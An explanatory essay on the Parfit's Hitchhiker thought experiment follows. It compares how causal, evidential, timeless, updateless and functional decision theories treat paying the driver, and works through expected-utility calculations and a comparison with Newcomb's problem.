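# Parfit's Hitchhiker as a test of decision theories

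## The story, the payoffs and the prediction

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what she wants and believes. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver, who reads people very well, predicts whether she will pay for the ride once they reach the city, and takes her there only if the prediction is that she will. The question is whether she should pay when they arrive, since she is then safe, the driver cannot undo the rescue, and paying would only make her poorer.

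If she would not pay, the driver can probably tell and will leave her behind, so she never has to decide whether to pay. That makes the case a useful test for theories of rational choice. The two standard theories are causal decision theory, on which an agent picks the act with the best expected effects, and evidential decision theory, on which she picks the act that it would be the best news to learn she had done. A follower of either theory would refuse to pay once rescued, so the driver usually leaves her to die in the desert. Followers of three newer theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) would pay, so they usually live. In all three, though in different ways, the link between the agent's choice and the driver's prediction still counts after the ride is over. The dispute is over whether this makes them better theories or only better suited to this driver.

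### Parfit's motorist

The case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where it takes up two paragraphs and involves no hitchhiker. Parfit, a British moral philosopher, was asking whether the Self-interest Theory can defeat itself. This theory holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that her own life go as well as possible for her. A thief who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, and keeps getting caught, does badly by pursuing his own interest, but Parfit sets this example aside because the thief is merely incompetent. He is interested in people who never make such mistakes and still lose out because they are disposed to be what he calls "never self-denying". Such a person may love her friends and act on all sorts of desires, but she never does what she believes will be worse for herself.

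Parfit's opening example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she works herself into exhaustion and depression. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would do so only if her desire to write well were weaker, and then she would find the work boring. This example assumes that happiness is what makes a life go well. If self-interest instead means getting what one most wants, it isn't clear that Kate's overwork is worse for her. Parfit therefore needs another example, which he sets in a desert.

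In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He can't pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is never self-denying. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise, and the stranger can see that he knows it. He spends the night stranded. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when that is worse for him, the stranger would have driven him home.

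Most people's first thought is that he should simply decide, there in the desert, to keep his word, since making that decision would be good for him. Parfit considers this and rejects it: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." If the motorist really can decide to pay, it must be because he believes that he will not go on being never self-denying, and Parfit adds the assumption that he would believe this only if it were true. So the way out amounts to having a different disposition, which is what the example was meant to show would be better for him. (Parfit's own moral was a mild one. He thought that the Self-interest Theory survives the case, because it does not tell people to be never self-denying where that would cost them.)

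### The version now in use

Later writers raised the stakes and added numbers. In Yudkowsky's blog post *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the traveller is on foot, running out of water and soon to die. She and the driver are both perfectly selfish and ideal game theorists. The driver is Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for his work on fleeting facial expressions, and he asks her to pay him $100 from a cash machine in town. She says yes, but he tells her that she is lying and drives off.

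*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the figures that have become standard: a fee of $1,000, a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy, and a death as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The dollar amounts stand for utility, or how much the agent values each outcome. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) keeps the $1,000,000 but lowers the driver's accuracy to 70%. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives no accuracy figure. According to the entry, a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces may be enough, provided the agent values a real shift in her chance of survival at more than $1,000.

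Two of these changes affect the decision problem itself. Parfit's stranded motorist always gives himself away, but a driver with 99% reliability (the probability that the prediction matches what the hitchhiker would do) is sometimes wrong. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay therefore has a small chance of a free ride, and one who would pay has a small chance of being left to die. The driver's selfishness also matters, because a kind driver would rescue anyone, and being disposed to refuse payment would not reduce the hitchhiker's chance of rescue. Arbital counts the driver's ordinary motives, which most predictors in this literature lack, as a merit of the story.

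In the desert, the driver questions the hitchhiker, watches her face and predicts whether she would pay on reaching the city. In Arbital's version, the driver can ask follow-up questions, such as whether she has really thought it through or is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will think another in town. The driver then gives her the ride or leaves, depending on the prediction. The hitchhiker chooses whether to pay only if she gets the ride, once she is standing in front of the cash machine in the city. Three outcomes are possible: she is left in the desert, she gets the ride and pays, or she gets the ride and doesn't pay.

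| Driver's prediction | What the driver does | What the hitchhiker does in the city | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Rescues her | Refuses | 0 |
| She would pay | Rescues her | Pays | −1,000 |
| She would not pay | Leaves her in the desert | Never gets there | −1,000,000 |

The best outcome in the table, reaching the city and not paying, occurs only if the driver wrongly predicts that the hitchhiker will pay. If the driver's predictions are 99% reliable, this happens to one in a hundred hitchhikers who would refuse to pay.

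### What the story has to leave out

The problem only works if paying in the city leaves the hitchhiker worse off. In real life there are many reasons it might not, so the story has to rule out each of them.

If the driver could sue and recover the fee plus costs, refusing would cost more than paying, so everyone would pay whatever their decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore stipulate that the driver has no way to enforce the deal, and in Arbital's version the driver says small claims court isn't worth the bother.

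Concern for reputation, like a court, would give the hitchhiker a selfish reason to pay. A hitchhiker who expects to need more lifts, or who lives in a town where drivers talk, may lose more than $1,000 by not paying this one. A popular retelling by Szpiro (2019), in *No ATM in the desert*, rules this out by supposing that the driver and hitchhiker are unlikely ever to meet again. He compares their situation to that of a waiter and a diner at an expensive restaurant to which the diner will never return. She has no selfish reason to tip, and a waiter who can see that she is from out of town has no selfish reason to serve her well. Politicians do have a selfish reason to keep their promises, because they want voters to re-elect them.

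The hitchhiker must also place no value on keeping promises, on gratitude, or on fairness to the driver. If breaking her promise felt as bad to her as losing $1,500, refusing would have a payoff of −1,500 and paying would still have −1,000, so the theories would no longer disagree. This stipulation is the hardest to keep in mind. Arbital concedes that the reader would probably pay out of honesty, and asks her to work out instead whether an ideally selfish agent would survive. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that paying is rational, admit that the story has moral overtones, since the refuser betrays someone who has just saved her life. A reader's strong feeling that one ought to pay is therefore weak evidence about decision theory, at least until she discounts the part of it that comes from ordinary decency.

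Finally, the story must exclude any means of precommitment, an earlier act that binds a later choice. If the hitchhiker could sign a contract in the desert that took the money automatically, she would sign it at once, whichever of the theories under discussion she followed. Signing would come before the ride and bring it about, so it would be an ordinary purchase. As Szpiro puts it, the lift and the payment come in the wrong order, and without such a device nothing secures the later payment. Whether she gets the ride then depends only on what she would actually do when payment is due and on the driver's ability to foresee it.

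### Expected utility

All the theories in the dispute tell an agent to maximise expected utility, so it is worth having the idea in hand. An agent takes each outcome that an act might lead to, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the results. Parfit gives a small example. An act has a nine in ten chance of bringing some benefit B, and a one in ten chance of losing a benefit twice as large. Its expected benefit is 9/10 of B minus 1/10 of 2B, which comes to seven-tenths of B. The general formula, as it appears in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is

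EU(A) = U(O₁) · Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ) · Cr(Sₙ)

Here A is the act, S₁ to Sₙ are the states the world might be in, O₁ to Oₙ are A's outcomes in those states, U is how much the agent values an outcome, and Cr is her credence, meaning how probable she thinks a state is.

The same arithmetic gives the prospects of the two kinds of hitchhiker before the driver has looked at them. With 99% reliability:

- would-payer: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
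- would-refuser: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Being a would-payer is better by 979,010. With Topper's 70% accurate driver, the expected payoffs are −300,700 for a would-payer and −700,000 for a non-payer, so the gap is smaller but still about four hundred times the fee.

Once the hitchhiker is in the city, she can see that she is safe. If she treats that as settled, the risk of being left in the desert no longer enters her calculation, and she compares a certain 0 for refusing with a certain −1,000 for paying. Nobody disputes this calculation or the one that includes the desert; the dispute is over which should guide her at the cash machine. Yudkowsky and Soares say, roughly, that the rival theories share the instruction to maximise expected utility but differ over how an agent should work out what would happen if she did one thing or the other.

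### Newcomb's problem

Parfit's Hitchhiker resembles Newcomb's problem, which is older and more famous. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if, and only if, she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The predictor has left, and the agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing").

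Two natural ways to reason about this choice give opposite answers. If an agent takes both boxes, the predictor most likely foresaw it and left box B empty, so she leaves with $1,000. She should therefore take only box B. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate that even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking only box B and $101,000 for taking both. On the other hand, the money is already either in box B or not, and in both cases taking box A as well gets her another $1,000.

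*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a simpler version of the puzzle that is closer to Parfit's Hitchhiker. The agent gets the predictor's box whatever she does, and decides only whether to take the small sum too. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) reproduces a version by the philosopher James Joyce that is closer still, because it has no boxes. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he thought you would turn the bill down, so whether you have the million is already settled.

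The two cases still differ in one respect, because the person on the way to the bank doesn't know what the psychologist did on Friday, while the hitchhiker, standing in the city, knows what the driver did. Her case is therefore closer to the transparent Newcomb problem, in which both boxes are see-through and the agent looks before she chooses, than to the ordinary version Szpiro compares it to. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent problem to a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. Greene finds it earlier, in a 1981 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose subject first takes whatever is in the opaque box, learns what it is, and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. The hitchhiker likewise receives the large good before she makes the small choice. Greene lists Parfit's page among the discussions of the problem, but warns that when Parfit calls his motorist transparent, he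 means that others can read the motorist, not that the motorist can see what the predictor has done.

In the transparent problem, the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave $1,000 behind. Similarly, the driver gives the hitchhiker a ride if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will hand over $1,000 once in the city. Seeing the million in box B corresponds to seeing the city, and leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying. Subtracting 1,001,000 from each outcome in the transparent problem gives exactly the hitchhiker's payoffs, and subtracting a fixed amount from every outcome cannot change which option is better.

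| Transparent Newcomb problem | Winnings | Minus 1,001,000 | Parfit's Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B full, agent takes both | 1,001,000 | 0 | Rescued, refuses |
| Box B full, agent leaves the $1,000 | 1,000,000 | −1,000 | Rescued, pays |
| Box B empty, agent takes the $1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | Left in the desert |
| Box B empty, agent leaves the $1,000 | 0 | −1,001,000 | No counterpart |

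Yudkowsky and Soares call the two choices "precisely equivalent" and use this to challenge people's intuitions. Some philosophers feel that one should pay the driver but also take both visible boxes. Since the payoffs and the kind of prediction are the same, it is hard to see what could justify the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the framing causes the different intuitions. The most vivid detail in one story is the cash left in a box, while in the other it is death in the desert, along with a debt to one's rescuer.

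The two problems differ only in the bottom row of the table. An agent who finds box B empty can still take or leave the $1,000, while a hitchhiker whom the driver has abandoned has nothing left to decide. A full plan for the transparent problem therefore needs two entries, one for a full box and one for an empty box, while a plan for the hitchhiker needs only one. Any statement of the transparent problem must also specify which choice the predictor is predicting. In Drescher's own version, as Yudkowsky notes in a correction to his post, the predictor fills the box only for someone who would leave the $1,000 whether box B was full or empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do if the box were full. Under their rule, leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box gains her nothing, because the predictor was not predicting that choice, and the extra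 row does not affect what she should do when she sees the million.

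## Why causal and evidential decision theory both refuse to pay

Causal and evidential decision theorists have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, so it is a little surprising that both advise the hitchhiker not to pay. The easiest way to see why is to compare the two theories' formulas.

Each theory scores an act by its expected utility, given everything the agent has observed. Write a for the act, x for what she has observed and o for an outcome, with Cr for credence and U for utility as before. In the versions that Yudkowsky and Soares use, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) come out as

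EDT: EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | x, a) · U(o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | x, do(a)) · U(o)

The sign Σ means that she adds up over all the outcomes, and the upright bar means "given". Under EDT, she asks how likely each outcome would be if she learned that she was going to do the act. Under CDT, she uses the operation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. She sets the act to a in her picture of the world, changes whatever the act would cause, and leaves the rest as it was. *Evidential Decision Theory* (Ahmed, 2021) describes the contrast as one between what decisions reveal and what they cause.

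Ordinary English has both kinds of supposing. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did, because the play exists. But if Shakespeare hadn't written it, probably nobody else would have. EDT treats an act as in the first case, by adding the supposed fact to what we know, while CDT treats it as in the second, by altering one event and tracing its effects.

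In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reduce the difference between EDT and CDT to a single term. Let K be a way the world might be in respects the act doesn't influence, such as what a predictor did yesterday. An agent following EDT weights K by its probability given the act, Cr(K | a), while one following CDT weights it by its unconditional probability, Cr(K). The calculations are otherwise the same, so the theories can disagree only where the act is evidence about something it doesn't influence.

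### The calculation in the city

For the hitchhiker, K is the driver's decision. She is standing at the cash machine, so she already knows how it went. Her credence that the driver rescued her is 1. It is still 1 given that she pays, and still 1 given that she refuses. The two weights are equal, and both theories give

- pay: 1 × (−1,000) + 0 × (−1,000,000) = −1,000
- refuse: 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1,000,000) = 0

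She refuses.

It is tempting to think that the driver's 99% reliability must come in somewhere. Imagine a thousand would-payers and a thousand would-refusers who all meet this driver. She takes 990 of the would-payers to the city and ten of the would-refusers. Every one of the 990 ends up at −1,000, and every one of the ten ends up at 0. An EDT agent who knows that she is in the city compares the average payer in the city with the average refuser in the city, and the refuser is better off by the whole fee. Reliability settles how many refusers arrive, but it has no bearing on how well they do once they are there. (Refusing does tell her something, namely that the driver made one of her rare mistakes. It is a mistake in the hitchhiker's favour, and it costs her nothing.)

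When the driver asks the hitchhiker in the desert whether she will pay, her answer depends on what she expects to do in the city. Arbital describes her reasoning under each theory. If she follows CDT, she knows she will reason that nothing she does in the city can put her back in the desert. If she follows EDT, she knows that paying will bring no further good news about her rescue, since by then she will have all of it. Either way, she foresees that she will refuse, so she cannot sincerely say yes. In 99 cases out of 100, the driver recognizes this and leaves without her. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the argument requires her to be clever enough to predict her own behavior. A less clever agent who wrongly believed that she would pay could sincerely say so.

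### Closing her eyes

Followers of EDT take only the opaque box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. Followers of CDT take both boxes, because their choice can't affect what is inside. Both Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker involve a predictor, so why does an EDT agent give up $1,000 in the first but refuse to pay $1,000 in the second?

A small change to the story isolates the reason. Suppose that after the interview the driver bandages the hitchhiker's eyes, and the hitchhiker faints. She wakes with a phone in her hand, not knowing whether she is in the city or still in the desert. A recorded voice asks her to authorise a payment of $1,000, yes or no, before the bandage comes off. If she is in the desert, saying yes has no effect, because the driver has already decided whether to rescue her, based on a prediction of this answer. The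 authorisation is therefore not the kind of contract the original story rules out, since it comes too late to cause the rescue.

| Her answer | If rescued | If left behind | EDT score | CDT score, where p is her credence that she was rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,990 | −1,000,000 + 999,000p |
| No | 0 | −1,000,000 | −990,000 | −1,000,000 + 1,000,000p |

Under EDT she says yes by an enormous margin, while under CDT she says no by 1,000p. The EDT scores average over all thousand members of each group, including those in the desert. If her eyes were open in the city, she would average only over the members who arrived.

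Under EDT, her answer changes only because she can see the city. The fee and the driver's past decision are the same in both versions. While she is blind, agreeing to pay is excellent evidence that she has been rescued. Once she can see, she already knows she has been rescued, so paying is no evidence of anything she cares about.

### When refusal has probability zero

A technical gap in EDT can, in principle, let a hitchhiker survive. Her credence in an outcome given an act is a fraction whose denominator is the probability of the act. If she is certain that she won't refuse, the probability of refusing is zero and the fraction is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the usual convention of excluding acts with probability zero from the comparison. Paying is then the only act left, so she pays. Her certainty was therefore correct, and she could have honestly told the driver that she would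 pay. An EDT agent gets the ride if she starts out convinced that she will pay and is left behind if she starts out convinced that she will refuse, and EDT gives no grounds for criticizing her in either case.

This looks less like a solution in a simpler case. Suppose an EDT agent can take either $1 or $100, and is certain she will take the $1. She can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the general point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who noted in 1977 that sufficiently extreme beliefs about herself can lead such an agent to do anything.

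The gap also appears if the driver never errs. Nobody who would refuse then reaches the city, so refusing has probability zero there and its expected utility under EDT is undefined. CDT can still compare the two acts, since do(refuse) sets the act directly, however improbable it was. The difficulty doesn't arise if the driver is wrong one time in a hundred.

Evidentialists usually reply that nobody should be completely certain what she will do, if only because a cosmic ray might strike her brain and change her choice. In the plain hitchhiker problem, that restores the refusal. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing gives refusal a score of 0, which beats −1,000 for paying. But Yudkowsky and Soares show that this sort of doubt can also lead to bad choices. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up if a ray has flipped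 her choice. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, for a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1 and confirms her belief. A similar check-up could change the hitchhiker's choice in the city. If she thought that only a cosmic ray would make her refuse, and that she would then owe $1,500 for a check-up, she would score refusal at −1,500 and pay. She would survive because of the check-up fee, which has nothing to do with the driver.

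### Paying not to look

Suppose the bandaged hitchhiker may lift the bandage before she answers, and the driver foresaw this offer and allowed for it in her prediction. An EDT agent knows that if she looks and finds herself in the city, she will refuse to pay. Looking is therefore evidence that she is the kind of person who would refuse, and so is probably still in the desert. EDT assigns looking a value of −990,000, compared with −10,990 for keeping the bandage on and saying yes. She therefore turns down a free look, and would pay up to $979,010 to avoid looking.

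Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the theory, on the ground that a rational agent should never expect information to make her worse off. The idea has a proof behind it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Let E stand for a possible finding. Then

- choosing now is worth the maximum, over acts, of Σ Cr(E) · EU(a | E)
- looking first is worth Σ Cr(E) · (the maximum, over acts, of EU(a | E))

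An agent who chooses without looking must pick one act for every possible finding. If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each finding, so she can expect to do at least as well. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that sets the best tax regime for each state instead of one for the whole country.

Good's proof fails for an EDT hitchhiker because both lines of the proof use the same Cr(E), which assumes that her looking makes no difference to how likely each finding is. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* works through the Newcomb version, in which an EDT agent declines to peek into the opaque box. In the hitchhiker's case, the probability that she is in the desert is 0.01 if she keeps the bandage on and says yes, and 0.99 if she looks. Putting 0.01 into Good's formula for looking gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,000, which is $990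 better than keeping the bandage on. Looking would have that value only if it weren't evidence that she is a person who looks.

A causal theorist will object that the theorem does apply. Ahmed and Salow's statement of it requires that looking not *affect* anything on which the success of the agent's act depends, and lifting a bandage doesn't affect where the driver went an hour ago. On this causal reading, the EDT agent is refusing a harmless look. The theorem can't settle the dispute, because its conditions fail on an evidential reading and the two sides disagree about whether it applies.

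Evidentialists have better replies than this stand-off. One is that CDT agents also refuse free information, so if doing so refutes EDT, it refutes CDT too. In a case of Schwarz's, a psychologist has put $1 into whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if nothing favoured either, and nothing into the other. Someone who saw her do it offers you a 90% reliable note naming the box with the dollar. If you ignore the note, you can expect to get the dollar, since you will take the box she predicted. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents. A CDT agent therefore leaves the note unread.

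Another reply is that "look before you leap" was never a safe principle. Ahmed and Salow give a case without a predictor. A clock without numerals has one hand and sixty positions, and at a glance you can place the hand only to within one position either side. You can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even, for 60 cents each. If the hand is at 53, your glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, because you can't tell exactly which three positions your glance has left open, so you would do better not to look.

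Ahmed and Salow replace it with the principle that a rational agent makes her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so without giving anything up. Looking first usually achieves this. They don't discuss predictors, but their principle fits the bandaged hitchhiker rather well. Her yes takes effect only if she was rescued, so her payment already depends on the answer, and looking would only change her mind.

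Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they think its willingness to pay to avoid information in Newcomb's problem is one of its milder embarrassments. In their version, an agent pays $1 so that the experimenters won't reveal what is in the opaque box. She is protecting herself against a later self who would make what she now considers a bad choice, and if she could bind that later self she would keep the dollar. They contrast this with a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. He sees a red light, which is more likely if the coin went against him, and for $1 he can rig the lamp to show red in any later round. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is sure that he chooses the same way each time. If he pays, the red light is weaker evidence that he will be tortured, and in one version of the case his credence in torture drops from 0.9 to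 about 0.87. An EDT agent pays, although no later choice depends on it and the coin has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein take this to be the real proof of David Lewis's old charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Ahmed, whose answer they report, would reserve that charge for a theory that told people to tamper with their beliefs directly, say by taking a pill that made everything seem fine, which EDT doesn't do.

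The milder reading of the bandage assumes that "yes" is the right answer while the hitchhiker is blind. A causal theorist thinks "yes" is the wrong answer, so she sees the hitchhiker as spending money to preserve a mistake.

### Greene's argument from open and closed boxes

Greene objects to the same reversal without using an offer of information. He compares an ordinary or "closed" Newcomb problem with an "open" one, in which the agent already knows what the predictor did. In the bandage case, the hitchhiker knows that the driver either rescued her or didn't. She knows that if she learned she had been rescued, EDT would have her say no. If she learned that she was still in the desert, she would have no reason to say yes, since her answer would make no difference. (In Greene's own case, the agent would prefer to take the extra $1,000 either way.) She also knows that nothing she does now can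 raise or lower the chance of either. According to the argument, yes therefore can't be the better answer when she doesn't know whether she was rescued. Greene concludes that any satisfactory theory must give the same recommendation in the open and closed versions, and he rejects EDT because it doesn't.

The argument is appealing. Arntzenius (2007) similarly argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, and that EDT breaks this rule while CDT keeps it. The bandaged hitchhiker who says yes can foresee that if the bandage comes off in the city, she will wish she had said no.

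But this case-by-case reasoning is safe only if the act makes no difference to which case is likely. Signing an automatic payment contract in the desert, before the driver has decided, does make a difference. If the driver is going to rescue her, she is better off not having signed, and if the driver is going to leave her, signing makes no difference. By Greene's pattern of reasoning she shouldn't sign, yet everyone agrees that she should. Greene's argument avoids this counterexample because it also assumes that nothing she does now can alter the chances, but the evidentialist will ask what kind of chance he means. Her yes doesn't cause the rescue, but her credence in rescue is 0.99 given yes and 0.01 given no, and EDT evaluates her options using those credences. As Isaacs and Levinstein fairly put it, if you want to know how well you would do by performing an act, it makes sense to consider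 only the worlds in which you perform it.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who are also not evidentialists, generalise the point. Each way of working out what would happen if one acted differently has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't provide a neutral test between theories. That seems right as far as it goes, and Greene's argument is still a clear statement of what an evidentialist has to accept. She must say yes before removing the bandage, knowing that nothing she sees afterwards could give her a reason to have said it. Her best reply to the objection that she will regret her answer is probably to compare how many people are in the city after each answer. Of a thousand people who say yes, 990 are in the city and regret their answer, compared with only ten of a thousand who say no, though those ten are pleased with theirs.

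Even if the argument succeeds, it requires only that a theory give the same answer with eyes open and eyes closed. CDT meets this requirement by recommending refusal in both cases, but a theory that recommends paying in both would meet it too, so the argument doesn't favour refusing. Greene goes on to defend the second kind of theory.

### What the two theories have in common

It helps to line up three moments at which the hitchhiker might settle the matter.

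| When she chooses | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| In the desert, before the driver decides, with a binding contract on offer | Signs | Signs |
| After the driver has decided, still bandaged | Says yes | Says no |
| In the city, able to see | Refuses | Refuses |

Under CDT, the hitchhiker's answer changes from paying to refusing once the driver has decided, because nothing she does after that can influence the rescue. Under EDT, it changes later, when she learns what the driver did. Both have happened by the time she reaches the cash machine, so she refuses under either theory. The long dispute over the two theories is about the middle row, where the driver has decided but the hitchhiker doesn't yet know the outcome. She is never in that position in the original story.

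If refusing is a mistake, it comes from something the two theories share, which Greene calls straightforward maximisation. This means always choosing the act that is best at the time of decision, given what one knows by then. Both formulas include the observation x, so once the agent sees that she is in the city, neither gives any weight to the possibility of being left in the desert. This fully explains why an EDT agent refuses, since she pays when the bandage is back on, but it only partly explains why a CDT agent does. As the middle row shows, a CDT agent who ignored what she could see would still refuse, unless she also judged the payment from a point before the driver decided, or counted the driver's prediction among the things that depend on her choice.

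The shared refusal also weakens an argument that evidentialists use against causal theorists. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, say the best-known argument for EDT is that its followers can expect to end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Greene notes that Gibbard and Harper used a version in which the agent can see inside the box to show that this argument also works against EDT. An EDT agent who sees the million takes the extra thousand as well, and so usually finds the box empty. If ending up poorer or dead counts against a theory, which is a separate question, then Parfit's Hitchhiker counts against EDT as much as against CDT.

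## How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory come to pay

The hitchhiker will pay only if her decision theory takes into account the possibility of being left in the desert, even after she can see that she is out of it. Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) all do this by treating her choice as the output of a fixed procedure, and the driver's prediction as an earlier attempt to compute that output.

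### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky announced TDT in the 2009 blog post that put the traveller on foot, and set it out in a long 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*. Two calculators illustrate its central idea. Suppose one in Mongolia and one on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every circuit in both but haven't done the multiplication yourself. A trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each number an even chance of appearing on each screen. If the screens were independent, the chance of seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune would be one in four. Yet you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if that happens, because you know that the screens will agree.

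Ordinary causal diagrams can't represent this. Once you know the complete physical state of both machines, learning about their shared history, such as the factory that made them, gives you no further information. The diagram therefore implies that your remaining uncertainty about one screen is independent of your remaining uncertainty about the other. To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your ignorance of a mathematical fact, which behaves in the diagram much as ignorance of a common cause would. He doesn't mean that the number physically affects the circuits.

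He then gives the agent's own decision a node of the same kind. Her reasoning is a computation too, and someone who predicts her well is like the other calculator. For each output that her present computation might have, she works out how good the world would be, in expectation, if the computation had that output. She then returns the best one. In the notation used for the older theories,

TDT: EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | this computation outputs a) · U(o)

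A computation in this sense includes its input. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm whose answer depends on the number you give it, while 678 × 987 is a computation with only one answer. The hitchhiker's computation is "what to do, given that I am in the city", and it has the same answer whether she runs it at the cash machine or the driver runs it in the desert. A driver who is right 99% of the time isn't running quite the same computation. For such cases, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to the arrow, a method he admits is somewhat ad hoc.

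According to Arbital, a follower of TDT at the cash machine reasons that if her algorithm for the city had the output "refuse", she would have died in the desert. Refusing therefore gets a very low score, and she pays. Arbital adds that she reasons this way "even without the updateless feature", but whether that is true depends on what the updateless feature is.

### Updateless decision theory

The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 on the forum LessWrong, in a post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being a program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and everything it senses, and must return an output Y. The world is a program too, or a list of programs that the world might be, and S runs inside it as a subroutine. The hitchhiker's world might look like this:

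```
if the driver's prediction of S("city") is "pay":
    drive to the city
    if S("city") is "pay":  payoff = -1,000
    otherwise:              payoff = 0
otherwise:                  payoff = -1,000,000
```

On receiving X, the agent considers each possible Y and asks how the world-programs would run if S returned Y on that input. Her rule is to return the Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how the programs run, U(E) is how much she values that history, and P_Y(E) is how probable she thinks it is, supposing that S returns Y.

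This rule doesn't update on X. The input "city" determines which of S's outputs she is choosing, but it doesn't delete the last line of the program. An EDT or CDT agent in the city gives that line probability zero, while a UDT agent still considers it. It matters to her because the driver's prediction, and therefore whether she is left in the desert, depends on S("city").

In most problems, a UDT agent behaves exactly as if she had updated on what she has seen, even though she does not update. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, scoring more for better forecasts. Her forecast after seeing two reds affects her score only in runs of the program that begin with two reds. The other runs add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect her choice. She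 therefore does best by giving the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is also the forecast she would make by updating. Agents who update and agents who don't choose differently only when an output has effects in histories where the agent never receives that input, as it does when somebody predicts her.

Under Dai's original rule, the agent chooses an output only for the input she has received. He revised it in 2010 so that she chooses a whole policy, an output for every input she might receive, and then follows it for the input she has. The hitchhiker has only one input to choose an output for, so she pays under both versions.

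A policy is best relative to some starting beliefs, and UDT doesn't specify how far back she should go for them. In the plain hitchhiker case, this hardly matters. If she judges the policy from a time when she had only a one in a million chance of being stranded and meeting this driver, the expected loss from paying and the expected loss from refusing both shrink by a factor of a million, and paying is still better. The starting point would matter if her earlier self had also expected to meet people who reward refusers.

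### The formula and the graph for functional decision theory

FDT is the version that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for philosophers, and it looks deliberately like CDT. Write F(x) for the output of the agent's decision function when she observes x. The two rules are then

CDT: EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | x, do(a)) · U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

In FDT, the operation do( ) sets the output of a function, where in CDT it sets a bodily movement. The observation x has also moved. A CDT agent takes it as given, while for an FDT agent it only determines which output she is setting. (In the original notation, F takes her credences and her picture of the world as inputs as well. The function therefore refers to itself, which Yudkowsky and Soares show to be harmless.)

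The agent also needs a graph of what depends on what, with arrows that stand for causes in CDT and for subjunctive dependence in FDT. Two things are subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not one causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT graph for the transparent Newcomb problem has one node for the function's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty box. The prediction depends on the full-box node and on a node for whether the predictor is accurate this time. The prediction determines whether the box is full, and therefore which of the two outputs controls what the agent's body does.

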